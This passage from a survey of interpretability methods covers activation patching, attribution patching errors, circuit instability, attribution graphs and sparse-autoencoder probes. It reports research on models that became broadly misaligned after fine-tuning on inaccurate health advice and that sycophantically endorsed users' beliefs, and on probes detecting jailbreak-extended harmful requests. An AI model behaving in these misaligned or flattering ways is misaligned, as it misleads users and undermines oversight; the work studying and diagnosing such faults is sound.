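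Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) of several models by both effects and computed the rank correlation between the two. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification, with all the names replaced, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

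This correlation gives every head equal weight, including heads with almost no effect, so a low value doesn't prove that the important heads change places. The important heads do change places in the one circuit that researchers have mapped in enough detail to check.

The problem is easy to miss on artificial benchmarks. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from ordinary programs because they already know the correct circuits. For 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured practically no interaction for any component. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still misrank the components of a trained model.

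### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. One example says that Mary and John went to a store, then stops at "John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one, before it converts scores to probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

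To find the heads responsible, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated, and patched in activations from these prompts. They used path patching, which changes only what a head sends directly to a chosen target. They began with the heads that directly affect the output, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

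| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same position by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this signal to the last token, where it steers the name movers away from "John" |
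| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy names to the output when the name movers are missing |

To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, replacing their activations with averages. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the search on the damaged model, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and kept the eight strongest as the backup heads. They suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they did not test this.

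With everything outside the 26 heads averaged out, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. It also supported a correct prediction. If the model works by spotting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should confuse it, and the error rate did rise from under 1 per cent to 23 per cent. (Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.)

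In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. For some sets of heads, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, so the full model contains mechanisms that the circuit leaves out. They also left the feed-forward layers in place throughout, and the model can't do the task if all but the first of these layers are removed.

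### Missed causes and self-repair

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the head names below, the layer comes first, counting from 0. Ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Group | Denoising effect (rank) | Noising effect (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
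| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |

A developer who used only noising, currently the usual method, would conclude that name mover 9.6 was among the most harmful heads in the model. With denoising alone, the developer would miss S-inhibition head 8.6. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so patching a clean activation into this head has little effect while the rest of the model runs on those prompts.

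Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interaction, but it can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings correlate at 0.919, but none of the four induction heads ranks in the top 26 under noising. Both prompts contain a repeated name, so patching between them reveals little about how the model detects the repetition.

The measurements also suggest that only some of the eight backup heads act as replacements for the name movers. With the name movers ablated, the noising effect of head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming the correct answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. The two studies used different ablations, and Wang and colleagues looked only at direct effects on the output, so these results don't refute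 theirs.

Similar compensation occurs in a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years. Ablating one feed-forward layer lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and ablating another lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of the two. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of self-repair (the "Hydra effect") in which later components restored about 70 per cent of what an ablation removed. At that rate, ablating a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference would lower it by only about 0.6.

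Self-repair can hide the cause of a bug from a developer and also keep a fix from working. Suppose one head promotes the "Search" click and another can take over. Ablating the first head barely changes the click, so the developer may wrongly rule it out. Even if they correctly identify that head as a cause, switching it off won't fix the agent.

Testing heads in groups would reveal the second head, but GPT-2 small already has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three, so testing every group is impractical in large models. Gradient estimates reduce the compute needed for each single patch, but not the number of groups. Wang and colleagues avoided an exhaustive search by first working out what the heads did, then removing a whole functional group together.

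### The subspace-patching illusion

Since features are often directions rather than whole components, researchers also patch along a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. They can train the direction so that patching along it best produces the wanted output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce that output even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

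Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose we patch the activation for the input 1, (1, 0, 1), with the activation for the input 5, (5, 0, 5), along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have replaced the input, even though it left the third unit unchanged. The difference in the first unit determined the size of the patch, and the patch changed the output through the second unit.

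Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the neurons of the layer 8 feed-forward block to carry the order of the two names. Patching along this direction removed 46.7 per cent of the logit difference, but only 13.5 per cent after they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output. Patching all the block's neurons at once increased the logit difference by 8 per cent, slightly strengthening the correct answer.

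A direction trained in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching along it removed 140.7 per cent of the logit difference, so the model now preferred the wrong name on average. Patching removed 127.5 per cent without the disconnected part and 123.6 per cent when applied to the whole residual stream. Everything earlier layers write at that token must pass through the residual stream, so an unused side route is less likely.

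The illusion also matters for repairs. Makelov and colleagues show that some weight edits meant to change a stored fact closely resemble patches of this kind. This would explain why such edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the test to the small network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Patching along this unit changes the output from 1 to 5, but only to 1.8 after they remove the disconnected part of its direction, so the test would reject the correct answer.

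The result of 1.8 depends on keeping the shortened direction at its reduced length. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the suspect direction, and if both directions are rescaled to length 1, both give 5. The test can't identify the right direction in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the labels in the toy example artificial because rotating the hidden layer can swap the directions' roles. They argue that such a rotation in a real model would have to mix separate components.

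Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the feed-forward patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component among several can matter without changing the answer on its own, and that three components with this effect would together change it reliably.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a representation. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as real facts about the network, even if ordinary inputs don't use them in this way. A developer who only wants to control the agent may not care. One who wants to know why it clicked "Search" needs more than a direction that changes the click, and the result for the whole feed-forward block is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone splits up a direction. (Two parts of the block could still cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues find it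 implausible that most such layers would contain a pair like this.)

### Activations that no prompt produces

The small network never produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1), because its first and third units are always equal and its second is always zero. But patching the third unit alone also gives an activation that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). An unnatural activation is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the patch used the wrong direction.

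Makelov and colleagues checked how their patch changed the feed-forward block's output in GPT-2. The output barely distinguished the two orders of the names before the patch, but afterwards it distinguished them strongly, in the opposite direction. The later layers were responding to a signal that the block doesn't normally produce.

Ablation has the same problem. Setting a component to zero may remove a constant that later layers rely on, and Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. Replacing the component's activation with its average over many prompts keeps the constant, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no single input produces that average. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer activations from a second prompt, which tend to disturb the model less. But the rest of the model is still running on a different prompt, so the combination may never occur.

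Grant, Han and colleagues (2026) take up the problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. A developer can at least compare patched activations with those from ordinary runs, and be suspicious of effects that appear only when the patched activations fall outside the normal range.

### One pair of prompts, one baseline and one metric

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that recognise a political leader or make the answer a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

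A positive result also doesn't show what information the activation carries. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested a vision model trained to count objects. They took one object's middle-layer activation from an image with two objects and pasted it into the same place in an image with only that object. The model's count changed from one to two, though probes could recover little about the count from such activations. In the final layers, probes could recover the count from object activations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer.

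Whether two components interact can also depend on the metric. Suppose "Shop" and "Search" are the only options. The logit difference in favour of "Shop" is −4 when both components are corrupted, and each clean component adds 2. Noising or denoising one component then changes the logit difference by 2, so there is no interaction in logits. The probability of "Shop" is 2 per cent with neither component clean, 12 per cent with one and 50 per cent with both. Noising one component therefore lowers the probability by 38 percentage points, while denoising one raises it by 10, so the components do interact in probabilities.

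Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, but it can also be misleading. A patch that simply damages the model may lower the wrong answer's score and so appear to help the right one. They recommend computing several metrics and checking each answer's score.

In the car dealer example, pasting the activation from the "Browse for" run into the "Search for" run restored half of the probability that "Shop" had lost. To show that the correct click needs this activation, the developer would also have to run the noising experiment. To draw conclusions about another website, they would need new pairs of prompts from that site, and an agent's real failures rarely come with a matching successful run.

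## Gradient estimates of cause and the tracing of bad completions

To find which of a dictionary's latents caused a bad click, a developer would have to patch or ablate each one in a separate run. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses a dictionary with 2 million latents. At a tenth of a second per run, testing them all at a single token would take more than two days, and a web agent's prompt may have thousands of tokens. Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of each latent, then patch or ablate only a short list of candidates.

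### One backward pass instead of millions of runs

Let M be the output measure, such as the logit difference between "Shop" and "Search", and let a be the activation at some component. Patching changes a to a + δ, and its true effect is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching replaces M with the straight line that touches it at a, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion. The estimated effect is

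Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

where the gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes with each number in the activation. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the patch changes the activation by (2, 1), the estimate is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the gradient for every layer and token at once. Scoring every component therefore takes only two forward passes to record the activations and one backward pass. Latents need no extra runs, because the gradient along a latent's direction d is ∇M · d.

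The estimate is good only if the slope stays roughly constant between a and a + δ. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of a, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At a = 6 the output is 0.9975, and the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025. The estimated effect of patching a to 0 is 0.0025 × (−6) = −0.015, but the output actually falls to 0.5, a change of −0.50. When a is patched from 0 to 6 instead, the starting slope is 0.25, so the estimate is +1.5, while the true change is +0.50.

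When an agent is almost certain to click "Search", small changes in its activations barely change the probability of the click. If the developer measures that probability, the latents responsible for the click can all get gradient scores near zero. Measuring logits avoids this problem at the output, but attention also uses a softmax in every layer, which can flatten gradients in the same way.

### The size of the error and a correction

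Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the estimate into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the table of second derivatives of M, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. When the patch is small, the first part accounts for most of the error. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score:

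R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is safe, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the sigmoid example, the first part is −0.044 and the score is about 3.

Zhang and Wang found that the estimates can't be corrected using only the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, which would take less computation, because most of the relevant curvature comes from the layers after the neuron. In three model families, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent, worse than no correction.

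Their own correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. A second backward pass computes Hδ without building the whole table H, so the method takes about three times as long as ordinary attribution patching. For large patches, they split δ into K equal steps and repeat the correction at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the sigmoid example, the true change is −0.50:

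| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
| One correction | −0.059 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.49 |

In real models, one correction reduced the median error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent. The heads that matter most were harder to correct. For the five heads with the largest true effects, Zhang and Wang report the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

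| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

A single correction made the Pythia estimates much worse because the patches were too large for it. On factual prompts, even five steps left errors of about half the range.

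Still, the correction can change which components a developer investigates. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so a developer who tested only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, and the head's reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged it in advance. But flags are often false alarms. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off.

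Attribution patching did much better on dictionary latents. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the uncorrected estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. One likely reason is that patching a single latent changes the activation much less than patching a whole head does. The result is encouraging for work with dictionaries, but it comes from one small model and one task. Even a perfect estimate would only reproduce the result of patching one component at a time, so it would miss interactions between components.

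### A robot model in which the estimates failed

The estimates can also fail across a whole model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions in 10,000 recorded steps, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then compared attribution patching with exact patching at selected layers.

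The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for the model GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for the model π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the instruction reversed a direction, the estimates for four of π0.5's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were strongly negative. Excluding these cases raised π0.5's correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the failure by themselves.

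Wulff and Cangelosi patched the attention output of a whole layer, a much larger change than patching one latent. Even so, their result means a developer can't assume that estimates that worked on one model will work on a similar one. Running exact patches on a sample of components would reveal a failure like the one in π0.5. A later method, Guided-AP, uses a few exact measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

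### Circuits that change with the sample

Most automatic methods for finding circuits score every connection, or edge, between components, average the scores over many prompts, which might cancel some of the errors, and keep the edges with the largest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was about half its average effect. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

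Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from each set of prompts and searched for a circuit in each sample. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two 100-edge circuits would share about 72 edges.

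Changing the method's settings could matter even more. On a year-comparison task, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so there is little reason to prefer either for its accuracy.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 across resampled data as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also say that instability doesn't rule out a unique circuit in the model, since better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability. The index gives every edge equal weight, so the important edges may be more stable than its value indicates.

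*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) removed some of this instability by changing how the gradients are combined. The standard method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient along a path from one input to the other and multiplies it by the total change in the activation. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives it a score of 2.5, although the activation changed only where the gradient was 1. The paper's new method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each point by the change in the activation there, which gives a score of 1. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

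Better estimates did not remove the effect of wording. In GPT-2 small, Wu, Tonin and Cevher found two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement whose circuits shared almost no edges. They argue that a single circuit for a whole task may not exist. Méloux and colleagues found a milder effect, with an average index of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they averaged over many prompts before choosing edges and didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

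### OpenAI's search for the latents behind bad completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used attribution to debug two models that sometimes gave bad answers. In earlier work, their team compared a faulty model with a normal one, picked the latents whose activations differed most, and steered with each one. That method needs two closely related models, and the latents that differ most may not cause the fault.

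The new method needs only the faulty model. The researchers sample it repeatedly on the same prompt until they have one bad completion and one good one. For each latent i and each prompt token t, they estimate how much less likely a completion would become if the activation's component along the latent's direction dᵢ returned to its average level:

score = −(gₜ · dᵢ)((aₜ − ā) · dᵢ)

Here aₜ is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and gₜ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is higher when the completion is less likely. Suppose an activation is 5 above average along a latent's direction, and the gradient along that direction is −0.02 for the bad completion and +0.01 for the good one. The scores are 0.10 and −0.05, a difference of 0.15 in favour of the bad completion. The researchers average these differences over tokens and pairs of completions, then rank the latents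 by the average.

Both completions follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. The ranking shows which directions made the bad completion more likely relative to the good one. It can't explain why the model gave the bad completion one time and the good one another time, because that depended on random sampling. It would also miss a cause that first appeared in the completion's tokens.

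The first model had been fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and had become misaligned on unrelated topics too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of completions and kept the 100 latents with the largest differences. Many of these latents had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "hacker". The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, they used 148 pairs and again kept the top 100 latents.

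They checked both lists by steering. They suppressed each latent in the faulty model, added it to a separate model without the fault, and had GPT-5 grade the new completions. In both cases, more of the 100 latents chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than of the 100 chosen by the older method, and the average change was larger. This is good evidence that attribution can reduce 2 million latents to a list short enough for a developer to test.

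The same latent ranked first for both faults. It also had the strongest effect when added to a model without the fault, increasing misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. The words closest to its direction included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced aggressive, inflammatory text. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

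### A cause, a style or a lever

Adding a latent can change the output a lot even if that latent didn't contribute to the original fault. The 53 and 40 per cent figures come from adding the provocative latent to a model that didn't have the fault, so they are evidence only that adding it has a large effect. Suppressing it in the faulty model is a better test of whether it contributed.

A high attribution score is some evidence that a latent contributed to a completion. The score is zero if the activation is at its average level along the latent's direction, however steep the gradient. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore distinguish attribution, which looks for latents that did contribute, from methods that use the gradient alone and find latents that could. But for simplicity they ignore the dictionary's encoder and use the activation's component along each direction, so an inactive latent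 can still get a high score if its direction overlaps with those of active features.

The latent may also represent a style that both kinds of bad completion share. Harmful advice and excessive agreement may both use more emphatic language than the good completions. The latent would then separate good from bad completions without representing whether a medical claim was true or a user's belief was reasonable. Comparing pairs with the same tone, such as calm, accurate advice and calm, inaccurate advice, could test this. If the latent ranked lower on these pairs, it probably ranked first because of style.

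The latent most likely promotes a dramatic, hostile way of writing that makes both faults more common, but it doesn't explain how training on bad health advice led to misalignment on other topics. It might also be a poor target for a repair, because the passages that activate it most are long political arguments, and suppressing it could damage the model's legitimate writing about politics.

### Attribution graphs

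A ranked list of latents doesn't show how one affects another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs to trace these effects from the prompt to the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then in commercial use.

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads the residual stream and predicts what the feed-forward blocks will output. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Putting the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. On an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases. (Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts that the original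 got wrong or answered with at least 80 per cent confidence.)

A match of 50 per cent is too low for tracing a particular answer, so each prompt gets its own local replacement model. This model keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their original values and adds back the transcoder's reconstruction errors, so its output matches the original model's exactly. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, tokens and error terms. A latent active at strength 2 with a weight of 0.4 on a later latent contributes 0.8 to it, and the graph records this contribution as an edge.

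The test model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, which ran from latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents for saying each word's first letter, to a latent for saying "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs by changing latents in the original model, and the effects were broadly as predicted, with some deviations.

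These tests are necessary because an exact match in output doesn't guarantee that the replacement uses the same mechanism as the original. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to a Taylor expansion, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. The error terms appear in the graph as nodes with no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past them. The graphs are also very large. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour, and can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

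Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they don't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph only linked the answer to the "B" in the list of options. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. The graphs may also fail to explain why an agent clicks "Search" instead of "Shop", if the error depends on which part of the page or task the model attends to.

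Their improved version breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of latents, one at each of the two tokens. For the multiple-choice question, it showed that some heads attend to options carrying a "correct answer" latent. Moving this latent to a different option changed Haiku's answer. But the new graphs use ordinary dictionaries at every layer instead of transcoders, so the contributions through feed-forward blocks are no longer simple sums and may hold only for the prompt under study. The method also doesn't automatically identify what kept a head from attending elsewhere. To change one behaviour, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10 per cent of Haiku's heads, probably because other heads compensated.

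Developers outside Anthropic can use the original method on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers at EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since helped to replicate and extend the work. Each graph covers only one prompt, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges before pruning.

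## Dictionary features compared with simpler probes and prompts

A developer who only wants to detect or correct a fault can judge a dictionary by whether it works better than simpler methods, without settling whether its features are the model's own. The obvious alternative is a linear probe on the raw activations for detection and a better prompt for correction. If a dictionary's latents match the units the model works with, a few of them should beat these baselines, at least when labelled examples are scarce or the inputs are unfamiliar. A probe on five latents has only five weights that can fit accidental patterns in its training data, compared with 2,304 for a probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B.

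In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, a reader argues that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test. The model may not represent the property as a direction at the layer tested, or at any layer, or the property may be made up of many features. Suppose a property is the sum of 100 independent features with equal variance. The sum of any 16 of them has a correlation of √(16/100) = 0.4 with the property, so a probe limited to 16 latents will do badly, while a probe on the whole activation can use all 100.

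### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind in 2025, trying to detect harmful user requests from the activations of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. They had 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. They extended some harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also made harmless prompts out of harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. To test the probes out of distribution, meaning on inputs unlike the training data, they used another 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that the training set did not contain.

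Smith and colleagues measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing). A linear probe on the full activation scored 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 out of distribution. No single dictionary latent could separate even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse out of distribution. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the full probe.

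The dictionary's reconstructions left out some of the useful information in the activations. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations scored 0.002 lower than one on the originals for familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower for out-of-distribution prompts. A developer who tested the dictionary only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would perform poorly. The dictionaries may have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. They may also represent misleading patterns just as well as the real signal, so that using only a few latents gives no protection against those patterns.

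The dictionaries did help clean the data. In an early version, one of the best latents for telling the two classes apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team removed such differences before the final comparison, and removing them probably helped the full probe too.

After these results and similar ones from other groups, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained failures. Smith and colleagues also stress that one failed test is hard to interpret, because the task may have suited dictionaries badly.

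### A comparison on 113 tasks

Testing on many tasks reduces the risk of relying on an unsuitable one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. Choosing by test score would have favored methods that did well by chance. They ran this procedure once with five standard classifiers on raw activations, and once with SAE probes added to the options. Kantamneni and Engels say that an early advantage for SAE probes on noisy data disappeared once they chose by validation score.

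| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 tasks | Worse than the baseline overall |

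(For label noise and distribution shift, validation scores would have been a poor guide, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear probe.)

A latent can fail on new inputs. In one task, a latent automatically labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. Translating the prompts into French lowered the AUROC to 0.64, because the latent was not active on the French phrase at all. The label did not indicate that the latent worked mainly in English.

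A weak baseline can also make dictionaries look better than they are. When the SAE probes and the baselines both read only the last token of the prompt, the SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6 per cent when they could use every token, but fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could too.

The best result for a single latent came from a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Three LLMs voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On the apparently mislabelled sentences, one latent for ungrammatical text was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because a single latent is less able to fit labelling errors. However, the team could also have found the bad labels using logistic regression.

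### AxBench and the 2026 reply

Detecting a fault doesn't repair it. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), tests both detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents. To test steering, an LLM judge gives the model's output three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it sharply. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

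| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
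| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that weights which detect a signal may also reflect other things. Suppose an activation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is something unrelated. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly because n cancels. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises s by 2 and also lowers n by 1. The direction to steer with is (1, 0), because the model represents s along it.

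Jørgensen and Hansen mainly aim to rebut AxBench's conclusion about SAEs. They report that latents in Gemma-2-9B can steer about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. Their experiment differs from AxBench in several ways.

**Choice of latents.** AxBench sampled concepts from the automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues admit are often shallow. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents whose activity predicted a tag, dropped rare tags and latents with little estimated effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

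Jørgensen and Hansen used the same harmonic mean score as AxBench but tuned the steering strength more thoroughly, with 20 instructions for each latent instead of 10. They also set the latent to a fixed value, whereas AxBench added the latent's direction. They say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but AxBench reports choosing it separately for each concept, so this doesn't explain the difference in results.

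The LoRA score comes from AxBench and was measured on AxBench's concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on the new concepts. They did rerun prompting, and its scores rose too, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might also have improved.

Easier labels are probably not the whole explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen's selected latents steered better than randomly chosen ones even with the original Neuronpedia labels. On the concept score alone, steering also came close to prompting.

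Both results can be true, since some latents steer well but most latents in a random labelled sample do not. But a developer whose agent clicks buttons that aren't there has to steer that behaviour, and can't switch to a concept with a better latent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production.

### Personal data at Rakuten

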